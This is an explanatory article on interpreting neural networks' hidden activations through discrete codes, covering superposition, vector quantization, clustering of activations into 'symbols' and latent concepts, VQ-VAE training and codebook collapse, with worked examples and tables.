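# Interpreting the Hidden Activations of Neural Networks with Discrete Codes

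## What a discrete code for a hidden activation is

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list that a layer inside the network produces for one input is a hidden activation. It is usually a vector of hundreds or thousands of real numbers, which people can't interpret just by looking at them. A discrete code is an entry from a finite list that stands in for all or part of such a vector. For example, "entry 417" might replace a thousand decimals. The substitution is useful because people can count the entries, look them up in a table and compare them.

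Much of this work concerns language models, most of which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token's vector separately. The heads and the MLP block add their outputs to a running vector, the residual stream, which all later layers read. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. A hidden activation in a transformer therefore belongs to one token, one layer, and one place within that layer, which can be the output of a head, the output of the MLP block, or the residual stream.

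### Why single neurons can be hard to read

An alternative to a code is to read the network's own units. A neuron in a transformer is one unit in the middle of an MLP block, and it produces a single number, its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron as adding that number times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A list of neurons may therefore not be a sufficient dictionary, as it would be if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing.

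*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave an influential explanation of how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Features are properties of the input, such as "this is in French". Suppose each feature the network represents has its own direction in the space of activations. An activation is then a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more than n features. These features interfere with each other, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

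In the smallest experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition", a model had to represent five features of unequal importance with two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the trained model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81, so a feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to its neighbours' readouts and −0.81 to the other two. Setting negative readouts to zero removes the larger error, and a small threshold removes the smaller one. This works as long as two features are rarely active together, which is why sparsity matters.

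Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that feature directions that are perpendicular, and so don't overlap, also make each neuron respond to several features if they are rotated away from the neuron axes. In late 2026, researchers also directly challenged the premise that neurons are unreadable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata reinterprets a famous neuron that fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars as detecting pointy objects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron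 Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reached a similar view of most neurons but conceded that some are genuinely polysemantic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture.

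These findings weaken the case for putting a codebook on MLP neurons, because the neurons themselves now offer a readable alternative to the codes. The case for a codebook on the residual stream is largely unaffected, because the residual stream's coordinates are not neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that one could transform such a space, undo the transformation in the weights that read from it, and get an identical model with different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition-type compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

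### Three forms of code

A codebook is the full list of codes, each with its own vector. The simplest scheme replaces an activation with one of the codebook's K entries. This is called vector quantization, and engineers first developed it for data compression. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. A small encoder transforms the activation, the method picks the codebook vector at the smallest squared distance from the result, and the researchers interpret all the tokens that share a code as examples of one concept.

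Take a codebook of three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the activation (3, 1). The squared distances are:

- to (1, 0): (3 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 5
- to (0, 1): (3 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 9
- to (−1, 0): (3 + 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 17

The activation therefore gets the first code. Cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length, gives 0.95, 0.32 and −0.95 for the three codes, so it selects the same one. The two rules always agree when the codebook vectors have equal length, but they can disagree otherwise. For example, if (3, 3) replaces (0, 1), the squared distance is 4 to (3, 3) and 5 to (1, 0), so the distance rule selects (3, 3), while cosine similarity still selects (1, 0).

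Only "code 1" is kept, and the vector rebuilt from it is (1, 0). The length has gone from about 3.16 to 1, and the second coordinate is now 0. The reconstruction error, which is the distance between the activation and the rebuilt vector, is √5, or about 2.24. The activations (30, 1) and (1, 0.2) would also get code 1, so no one could tell them apart from the code alone.

A richer scheme sums k out of C entries. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) choose the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to the activation and sum their vectors, each at full strength. In the example, k = 2 gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which restores the second coordinate and reduces the error to 2. The fixed strength keeps the result discrete. A sparse autoencoder also writes an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, but it scales each by a real number.

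A code can also be a string of bits, each recording the answer to a yes-or-no question about the activation. Suppose the questions are whether the first number is positive, whether the second is positive, and whether the first exceeds 2. Then (3, 1) becomes 111 and (1, −1) becomes 100. A choice of k codes out of C can also be written as a string of C bits with exactly k of them on. Without that restriction, a string of m bits can take 2^m values, and there is no need to store a vector for each one.

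Any of these can apply to part of an activation. *REAL* (2025), a method for steering language models, encodes the output of one attention head, splits the encoding into segments and assigns each segment a codebook index. The head's state is then represented by a short sequence of indices, so a fairly small codebook can represent many states by combining its entries.

### How much a code can carry

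A choice among N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits, so one code out of 1,024 carries at most 10 bits. For a sum of k codes chosen from C, N is the number of different sets of k codes. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 8 codes from 10,000, so such a sum carries at most about 91 bits.

| What the layer passes on | Bits at most |
|---|---|
| 1 code out of 1,024 | 10 |
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 (13.3 before rounding up) |
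| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 |
| 128 numbers at 4 bits each | 512 |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

Tamkin and colleagues use the comparison with 1,024 numbers to argue that codebooks are tight bottlenecks. This is true for small k, but it also depends on the width of the layer. A vector of 128 numbers at 4 bits each holds 512 bits, which is less than 100 codes out of 10,000 can carry. One of their own small models, with layers 128 numbers wide, summed 128 codes out of 20,000, which allows roughly 1,110 bits, more than twice as many as the vector holds. These counts are also for a single codebook. A layer with sixteen attention heads, each with its own codebook and 8 active codes, can pass on 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits for every token.

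In practice, codes carry less information than these ceilings, because a codebook reaches its ceiling only when all its states occur equally often. Tamkin and colleagues trained another of the small models on strings of digits, and it used only 11 of the 10,000 vectors in the codebook on its first MLP block. That lowers the ceiling from 13.3 bits to about 3.5.

### What discreteness buys and what it may destroy

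The most immediate benefit of a discrete code is that its symbols can be counted. In *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, Lee and Vijayan (2024) grouped the activations of trained image classifiers into at most 1,000 clusters per layer, which they call "symbols", and counted how often each symbol occurred with each of 78 object classes. They then guessed the class of a new image by looking up its symbols' index numbers in this table of counts. In ResNet18, the guess was right about 80% of the time in the last of the four layers they examined and 22% in the first. Chance is 1 in 78. The guess uses only the index numbers, so its accuracy directly measures how much class information they keep.

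Discrete codes also make edits exact. To change a continuous activation, a researcher must pick a direction and decide how far to move along it, and moving too far may produce a vector unlike any the network normally computes. Replacing one code with another doesn't require choosing a distance. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of a machine with 100 states, found codes that marked particular states, and swapped one for another while the transformer was running. Its predictions shifted towards those that fit the new code's state.

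Discrete codes also avoid the ambiguity of small values. When a feature has a strength of 0.52, it is unclear whether to count it as present. Tamkin and colleagues show that later layers can read low, medium and high values along a single direction as three separate signals, and they cite earlier work suggesting that networks pass information through weak activations that an interpreter would dismiss as noise. A code that is not chosen contributes exactly zero, so it cannot carry information in this way. This applies only to the parts of the network that use codes. If a model has codebooks only on its attention heads, its MLP blocks still write ordinary real-valued vectors into the residual stream.

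Discrete codes mainly lose gradation, because a code is either on or off, while a feature such as sentiment comes in degrees. Tamkin and colleagues share this worry, and answer that a network could activate several codes at once, use nearby tokens, or assign different codes to different degrees. But then the feature no longer has a single code, and some of the readability is lost. The opposite problem occurred in their state-machine model, where several states often shared a code, mostly states that led to similar next tokens. Another risk is that the procedure always returns the nearest codebook vector, even for an activation halfway between two entries or far from all of them. The code alone doesn't show whether the activation was one of these or in the middle of a tight cluster.

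### Frozen or fine-tuned, over time or over layers

Yu and colleagues leave the language model's weights unchanged and learn the codes from its recorded activations. The model still computes with the original vectors, so it can use information in small values that the codes leave out. Tamkin and colleagues instead insert codebooks into a pretrained network and train it further until it performs well with them. The codes then describe the values the network actually computes with. But this is a new network, as they acknowledge, and it often performs slightly worse than the original. A 24-layer model trained this way predicted the next token of Wikipedia text correctly about 46% of the time, compared with 28% when they kept the model's weights fixed and trained the codebooks only to rebuild its activations.

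Codes also form sequences, both across tokens and across layers. If a twelve-layer transformer processes five tokens and each token gets one code at each layer, the result is a grid of sixty codes. The codes along one layer, from token to token, form a sequence over time. Researchers have looked for rules in such sequences since the late 1980s, when they began extracting finite automata (machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them) from recurrent networks, which compute each hidden activation from the previous one and the next input. Such rules are harder to find in a transformer, because attention lets each token draw on all the earlier ones, so the current code alone may not predict the next one well.

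Reading the codes up through the layers at a single token gives a sequence of processing steps. If every layer has its own codebook, code 7 in layer 3 is unrelated to code 7 in layer 4. Much of the content still persists between layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses vector quantization across layers to collapse the repeated features into shared codebook vectors. The sequence may not behave as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one, if the code discards too much of what the next layer uses.

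## Grouping recorded activations into clusters

The simplest way to obtain a codebook is to cluster a trained network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. A researcher picks a layer, runs many inputs through the network, and stores the vectors that the layer produces. Some studies then reduce the number of dimensions, because distances between high-dimensional vectors are noisy and slow to compute. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into K groups of similar vectors. Each group becomes a code, with the group's mean as its codebook vector. A new activation gets the code of the group it fits best, usually the one with the nearest mean. The algorithm uses no labels, so researchers interpret each code afterwards by looking at the inputs that share it.

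### Two clustering algorithms

K-means looks for K centres that lie as close as possible to the activations. Call the activations x₁ to x_N and the centres μ₁ to μ_K, and let c(i) be the number of the cluster that xᵢ belongs to. The quantity to minimise is the total squared distance:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

The algorithm starts from K guesses and alternates two steps:

1. Assign each activation to its nearest centre.
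2. Move each centre to the mean of its activations.

Neither step can increase J, and the algorithm stops when the assignments no longer change, but it can stop at a poor solution. For example, suppose K = 2 and the points are (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1). From starting centres (0, 0) and (4, 1), k-means groups the two left points together and the two right points together, and J falls to 1. From (2, 0) and (2, 1), it groups the two bottom points together and the two top points together, the centres don't move, and J stays at 16. Researchers therefore often run k-means from several starting positions and keep the best result.

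Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until K remain. Under Ward's criterion, a common rule, each step makes the merger that adds least to J. Merging clusters with a and b members adds ab/(a + b) times the squared distance between their means. In the four-point example, merging the left pair adds 0.5 to J, as does merging the right pair, while merging the two pairs together would add 16. The mergers form a tree, so a researcher can cut it at any K and read two sibling clusters as parts of a broader one. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) uses a variant that stops at a distance threshold, so the number of clusters depends on the data.

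The drawback of hierarchical clustering is memory, because the standard algorithm keeps a distance for every pair of vectors. N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of vectors roughly quadruples the number of distances. For 200,000 vectors there are about 20 billion distances, and *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) puts the memory requirement at about 400 GB. K-means compares activations only with the K centres, so its memory grows in proportion to N. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) reports measured memory use of 450 GB for hierarchical clustering of 245,000 vectors and 13.6 GB for k-means on 906,000.

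### "Symbols" in image classifiers

In an image classifier such as ResNet18, a layer's output is a stack of grids, one per channel, and each grid position corresponds to a patch of the image. A photograph of a tiger may also contain grass and a river, so Lee and Vijayan isolated the region that shows the object before clustering. They took 200 training images from each of 78 classes, 15,600 in all, and kept those that the classifier labeled correctly.

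To find the region, they used a procedure that Lee and Vijayan (2023) designed in *Having Second Thoughts?* to check a classifier's answers. It passes the classifier's answer, such as "tiger", to a segmentation model, which locates the object named in a text prompt. The procedure crops the image to a box around the object and to four larger boxes, then runs the classifier on each crop. It keeps the region only if at least one of the five new answers matches the original. This filter favours easy images. In an earlier version, which blanked out everything except the object, ResNet18's answers before and after blanking agreed on only about 71% of images from these classes. The segmentation model is another source of error. *Two out of Three (ToT)* (2025) switched to broader class names because such models handle "dog" better than "retriever".

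Lee and Vijayan next pooled every region, whatever its size, into a 3-by-3 grid. At each of the nine positions, they collected the values from all channels into one vector, which gives nine vectors of 512 numbers per region in ResNet18's last block. They discarded vectors with uniformly low values, because otherwise the most prominent cluster centre would be the zero vector. They then compressed each remaining vector to three numbers with UMAP, a method that reduces the number of dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points together.

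They clustered the activations with X-means, an extension of k-means that also determines the number of clusters. It splits a cluster when doing so improves the Bayesian information criterion, a score that balances closeness of fit against the number of clusters. The resulting cluster centres, at most 1,000 per layer, are the symbols.

To classify a new region, Lee and Vijayan look up its nine symbols in their table of symbol and class counts, turn each symbol's counts into probabilities, and average the nine results. They convert the counts with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each count and divides each result by their sum. Applied to raw counts, the softmax greatly exaggerates differences. Counts of 30 and 20, for example, give odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Each symbol is therefore, in effect, evidence only for its most frequent class, even if it occurs almost as often with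 another.

They also repeated the test on ResNet18 with ordinary k-means and fixed numbers of clusters. The share of correct guesses was:

| Layer | 500 clusters | 1,000 clusters | 2,500 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 26.4% | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 43.1% | 47.2% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 80.5% | 81.9% |

Accuracy in the last layer was also around 80% for the other networks they tried, including a vision transformer.

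Lee and Vijayan then used the table in reverse, starting from a class. They averaged the probabilities that a region's nine symbols assign to that class and called the result the expected symbol score. A high score means the symbols are typical of the class. In the last layer, scores were higher when the classifier was right than when it was wrong, so a low score can flag a likely error.

For unusual inputs, Lee and Vijayan used images of 18 kinds of object that the classifiers had never learned. They took the class that the last layer's symbols suggested and checked how well the symbols in the first three layers fitted it. The fit was noticeably worse than for ordinary images, but part of the gap may come from how they found the regions. The ordinary images had passed the consistency filter, while for the unusual ones they simply gave the segmentation model the object's true name. The symbols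 also carried some information about the new objects. With a new table built from half of this data, Lee and Vijayan guessed the right kind of object in the other half 40–50% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance.

Adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations to the pixels that make a classifier fail, were harder to detect. Combining the scores from all four layers gave an AUROC close to 0.5, which is no better than chance. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random pair of cases, one from each group, in the right order. The method worked only when the researchers scored the symbols against the classifier's actual answer instead of the class suggested by the last layer's symbols. Even then, they located the objects using the labels of the clean images, which a system under attack would not have.

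These results show that the clusters carry information about the classes, but they are much weaker evidence that the network has a vocabulary of symbols. X-means reached its cap of 1,000 clusters in layers 3 and 4 of all four networks for which Lee and Vijayan list the counts, so the number of symbols there reflects the cap. They also found that many symbols were redundant, especially in layer 4, where symbols associated with the same classes could be merged. Increasing the number of clusters from 500 to 2,500 changed the accuracy by less than six percentage points in every layer. If the network had a definite set of symbols, one would expect some number of clusters to stand out, but none does.

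The high accuracy in layer 4 is also unsurprising. ResNet18 averages this layer's output over all positions and passes it to a single linear classifier, so training pushes the layer to separate the classes. Almost any sensible way of dividing up its activations would then predict the classes. The 22% accuracy in layer 1 is about 17 times chance, but colour and texture might account for it.

Accurate predictions from the symbols also don't show that the network uses the clusters. One of the adversarial results suggests that it relies on something else. The last layer's symbols still predicted the original classes of the altered images well, even though the classifier now got them wrong. Since ResNet18's output depends only on that layer's activations, the attack must have changed something in them that the symbols leave out, either within the object's region or in the background. Replacing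 one symbol with another inside the network would test this directly, but the cluster centres are points in UMAP's three-dimensional space, so they can't simply be put back into a layer with 512 channels.

### Latent concepts in language models

Dalvi and colleagues started a line of work on language models in which the clusters are called latent concepts. They studied BERT, a 12-layer transformer that processes a whole sentence at once. Their data was 250,000 news sentences with about 5 million tokens, but hierarchical clustering needs so much memory that they had to cut the tokens to about 210,000. They dropped function words such as "the" and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. They then grouped each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters using Ward's criterion.

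Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Some clusters reflected fine distinctions, such as two sibling clusters of decimal numbers, one containing percentages and the other amounts of money. Another cluster grouped "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", which Dalvi and colleagues read as a gender bias learned from the training data. Only 30% of the clusters matched a single part-of-speech tag, even with up to 10% of a cluster's tokens allowed to differ. This is the main argument for clustering over a probe, which can find only the categories a researcher thought to test. The 87% figure needs some caution, because people can find a connection between many sets of words. Purity scores and controls, discussed in a later section, set a stricter standard.

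Dalvi and colleagues first assigned each new token to whichever of these clusters had the nearest mean, but this was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. They instead trained a logistic regression classifier, which reached a precision of 75% on held-out data. Assigning tokens to the nearest mean works for k-means, because each k-means cluster consists of the points closer to its mean than to any other cluster's mean.

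Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, turned the clusters into a way to explain individual predictions, called LACOAT. It has four stages:

1. Cluster the activations of words from the training data, into 400 or 600 groups depending on the task.
2. For a new input, find the tokens that contributed most to the prediction, using integrated gradients, a method that scores each token's influence on the output.
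3. Assign those tokens' activations to clusters with a logistic regression classifier.
4. Ask a chatbot to describe what the input has in common with the cluster.

The third stage is least reliable in the last layer, which Yu and colleagues mainly use for explanations because its clusters fit the predictions best. In a BERT model trained to classify sentiment, the classifier picked the right cluster for 97% of activations in layer 5 but only 68% in the last layer. The right cluster was among its top five guesses for 94% of last-layer activations, which fits their explanation that the clusters in late layers lie close together. In a test with 50 explanations, annotators found that the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, while the chatbot's description helped in only 17.

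Yu and colleagues also tested whether the clusters matter to the prediction. BERT-type models classify a sentence from the activation of a special token. The researchers subtracted the mean of the most relevant cluster from this activation and counted how many predictions changed. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, 44% of sentiment predictions and 46% of toxicity predictions changed, compared with less than 0.2% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. On a task that required reasoning across sentences, 9% of predictions changed, compared with 0.6% for random vectors.

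This is a causal test, which Lee and Vijayan's study lacks, but the random vector is a weak control. Subtracting the mean of an activation's own cluster may leave little of the activation, and it also removes whatever all the clusters have in common. Accuracy on the two-class tasks fell to 56% and 52%, as one would expect if the model had lost nearly all of its input. Subtracting the mean of a different cluster would be a fairer comparison. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* made a more targeted edit when it used LACOAT as a baseline, removing only the part of the activation along the cluster's mean.

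LACOAT had the same memory problem, so it used at most 20 occurrences of each word. Hawasly and colleagues tested whether k-means could replace hierarchical clustering, using a BERT model trained to tag parts of speech. They counted a cluster as aligned if at least 95% of its words had the same tag. On the same 245,000 vectors, 60% of the k-means clusters were aligned, compared with 48% of the hierarchical ones. On all 906,000 vectors, k-means reached 68%, and the share of tags with at least one matching cluster rose from 60% to 76%. Using only small datasets had therefore hidden some of the structure. In 2026, Yu and colleagues aimed to scale this work further by replacing the clustering with a learned codebook.

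Even a good set of clusters leaves out what varies within each one. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They used k-means to place the initial centres of up to 32,000 regions, then learned ten directions of variation inside each region. The centres alone worked about as well as the full method in tests that edit the activations to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's continent. But using only the centres cut accuracy from 80% to 39% in a test about which position in a multiple-choice list holds the answer. A code that records only the region would therefore keep the continent but lose much of the information about the position.

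### Choices that shape the clusters

The layer determines what kind of similarity the clusters can capture. In BERT's embedding layer, before any attention, Dalvi and colleagues found many clusters of words that shared only a string of letters. Grammatical categories were clearest in the middle and upper layers. The layer is probably too early if a cluster contains one word or word fragment regardless of context, and probably too late if the clusters just repeat the network's output labels. In the RoBERTa model that LACOAT explained, 95% of the last layer's clusters came almost entirely from sentences with the same sentiment.

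The choice of distance matters because activations are not spread evenly around zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that they bunch around one dominant direction in every layer and model it examined, which makes nearly all of them look alike under cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Squared distance avoids this problem because subtracting the mean doesn't change it, but it is sensitive to the vectors' lengths. Similarities that are all close to 1 are a sign of the first problem, and clusters whose members have little in common besides similar lengths are a sign of the second.

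The number of clusters is hard to choose because J keeps falling as K grows. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard methods: the elbow method, which looks for the point where adding clusters stops helping much, and the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Neither gave reliable results. They settled on 1,000 clusters to avoid having many with over 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five distinct words. Unrelated inputs share a code when there are too few clusters, and several codes mean the same thing when there are too many, as in Lee and Vijayan's layer 4. The right number may also differ between models. As Shafran and colleagues increased the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000, most regions in Gemma-2-2B narrowed to specific words or patterns, while most in Llama-3.1-8B still covered broad themes.

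K-means can split common things across several clusters even when K, the number of clusters, is right, because it favours clusters of similar size. Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026), in *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*, clustered a frozen speech model's activations for spoken English words, with K set to the true number of distinct words, 8,372. The k-means clusters scored 88 out of 100 for purity, but only 26 for keeping all occurrences of a word together. Hierarchical clustering that merges by average distance, instead of Ward's criterion, scored 91 and 53 on the same measures. Clusters of nearly equal size are a sign of this problem when the things they represent have very unequal frequencies, as words do.

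Preprocessing can create or remove clusters before the clustering algorithm runs. UMAP can distort the distances between groups, so a grouping that disappears under a different random seed or setting may be an artefact of the compression. The effect of filtering is harder to notice. Dalvi and colleagues removed function words, so none of their clusters fits "the", but a nearest-centre rule would still give it a code. Such cases can be detected because their activations are unusually far from every centre. Preprocessing can also change the representation itself. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) runs k-means on sparse autoencoder features, on the grounds that the raw activations mix too many concepts.

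## Training a codebook on a frozen network

K-means groups the activations as they are, whereas a vector-quantized autoencoder learns to transform them while learning the codes. It has an encoder that transforms each activation, a codebook, and a decoder that rebuilds the original activation from the chosen code. Training adjusts all three, while the network under study stays frozen. The activations are processed in small batches, so they don't all have to fit in memory at once.

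### How the autoencoder learns

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced the design, known as the VQ-VAE, in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) to compress and generate images, speech and video. One experiment hinted at its later use in interpretability. They trained a VQ-VAE with 128 codes only to reconstruct speech, without any labels, and theFcodes it learned were related to phonemes (speech sounds). Guessing the phoneme from the code alone, they were right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes.

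Applied to a frozen network, the autoencoder processes each activation x in three steps:

1. The encoder turns x into a vector z.
2. The lookup finds the codebook vector e with the smallest squared distance to z.
3. The decoder turns e into x̂, an estimate of x.

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

The first term is the reconstruction loss. Gradient descent normally reduces such a loss by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect it, then adjusting the parameter in the direction that lowers it. But a small change in z usually leaves the lookup selecting the same code, so the loss doesn't change and the encoder gets no training signal. The straight-through estimator solves this by copying the gradient at the decoder's input, e, to the encoder's output, z, as if the lookup weren't there. *Variable-rate discrete representation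 learning* (2021) notes that the resulting gradients are biased but effective in practice.

This shortcut bypasses the codebook, so the reconstruction loss does not update the codes. The second term trains them by pulling the chosen code, e, towards the encoder's output, z. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its argument as a constant, so this term moves e but not z. The third term, the commitment loss, pulls z towards e. Without it, the encoder's outputs could keep growing and the codes might never catch up. Van den Oord and colleagues set this term's weight, β, to 0.25 and found that results varied little for values from 0.1 to 2.0.

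Suppose the activation is 3.5, the encoder turns it into z = 2.6, the codebook contains 2 and 4, and the decoder outputs the code unchanged. The nearest code is 2, so the squared reconstruction error is 2.25. The gradient at the decoder's input is 2 × (2 − 3.5) = −3, so a larger input would reduce the error. The straight-through estimator passes this −3 to the encoder's output. The commitment loss adds 2 × 0.25 × (2.6 − 2) = 0.3 to the gradient, for a total of −2.7. With a step size of 0.2, z rises by 0.54 to 3.14. (Actual training moves z indirectly, by changing the encoder's weights.) Since 3.14 is closer to 4 than to 2, the activation is now assigned code 4, and the squared error falls to 0.25.

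### Updating the codes with a moving average

Many implementations replace the second term with a moving average, which van den Oord and colleagues describe as an alternative. Each code keeps a running count N of the encoder outputs assigned to it and a running sum m of those outputs. When a batch assigns n outputs to the code, the update is:

- N ← γN + (1 − γ)n
- m ← γm + (1 − γ) × (the sum of the n outputs)
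- e ← m / N

The decay γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the influence of earlier batches fades. Suppose it is 0.9, the count is 10 and the sum is 20, which puts the code at 2. The next batch has three values assigned to the code, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which add up to 9. The count becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, the sum becomes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 9 = 18.9, and the code moves to 18.9 / 9.3, or about 2.03. This is only about 3% of the way to the batch's mean of 3. With a decay of 0.99, a common choice, the code would move to about 2.003.

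This is close to k-means, which also moves each centre to the mean of its members. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, prove that the standard codebook update converges to a k-means solution, possibly only a local optimum, if the encoder stays fixed and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. They also ask why researchers don't train an ordinary autoencoder, freeze it and run k-means on its outputs, which would take less computation. They know of no study that answers this.

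### Dead codes

If a batch assigns nothing to a code, its count and sum shrink by the same factor. In the example, they become 9 and 18, and the code stays at 2. A code can therefore get stuck where there are no encoder outputs. Such a dead code wastes capacity, and if most codes are dead, each remaining code has to cover many unrelated activations. This problem is called codebook collapse.

Dead codes can occur even in k-means. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) points out that assigning each vector to its nearest code can leave some codes with no vectors. Lu and colleagues argue that training the encoder makes this worse. Every training step shifts the encoder's outputs for all inputs, but only the codes chosen in the current batch are updated. By the time an input comes up again, its output may have moved closer to another code. Freezing the language model doesn't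 prevent this drift, because the autoencoder's own encoder is still being trained.

The problem can be especially severe in large codebooks, according to *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026). In Lu and colleagues' tests on face images, an existing method with 64-dimensional codes used 66% of the entries in a 64-entry codebook but only 3% in a 1,024-entry one.

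The share of codes in use can be misleading, because it counts a code chosen once the same as one chosen constantly. Perplexity, which is e raised to the entropy of the code frequencies, is more informative and can be read as the effective number of codes. Four equally common codes have a perplexity of 4. If 97% of the activations are assigned to one code and 1% to each of the other three, all four are still in use, but the perplexity is about 1.2.

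Researchers have several remedies:

**Starting from data.** Codes that start at encoder outputs, or at k-means centres, are more likely to have activations assigned to them than codes placed at random. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, combined this initialization with two of the other remedies, replacement and lower-dimensional codes. In their tests on images, each remedy they added raised the perplexity and lowered the reconstruction error.

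**Replacing unused codes.** Reyhanian and Wiskott counted each code's assignments over the last ten batches and moved rarely used codes to an average of recent encoder outputs. *NSVQ* (2026) lists the music generator Jukebox and the audio compressor SoundStream among the systems that use a similar method. In interpretability work, this method risks deleting codes for real but rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens, each batch has 512 tokens, and the method replaces codes that go unused for 100 batches. Those 100 batches contain 51,200 tokens, so there is about a 60% chance that the concept doesn't occur in them.

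**Using lower-dimensional codes.** The encoder can compress each activation to a few numbers before the lookup. Reyhanian and Wiskott compared sizes from 8 to 128 dimensions and got the best reconstructions with 8 and the worst with 128, but going below 8 sharply reduced quality. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that low dimensions mainly help by preventing dead codes. Their two methods, which also update the codes that a batch didn't choose, used the whole codebook with both 3-dimensional and 64-dimensional codes. With 8,912 entries, both methods produced better images with 64 dimensions than with 3.

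**Sampling among nearby codes.** During training, the method can pick one of the few nearest codes at random, favouring the closest. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* samples from the five nearest, with probabilities proportional to e^(−d/τ), where d is the squared distance and τ is a temperature. At a temperature of 1, three candidates at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 would have probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%. Sampling from five codes instead of always taking the nearest had a small benefit in that study, raising perplexity from 207 to 211.

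Using the whole codebook doesn't guarantee good codes. One method that Lu and colleagues tested used all 64 entries of a small codebook but scored 159 on a measure of image error, while their own two methods scored about 23.

### Two alternatives to a single lookup

Finite scalar quantization avoids dead codes almost entirely by not learning a codebook. In *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023), the encoder reduces its input to a few numbers, usually fewer than ten. The method squeezes each number into a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few levels. With three numbers and three levels each (−1, 0 and 1), there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible codes. If the encoder outputs (0.3, −1.2, 2.0), the function tanh squeezes these numbers to about (0.29, −0.83, 0.96), which round to (0, −1, 1).

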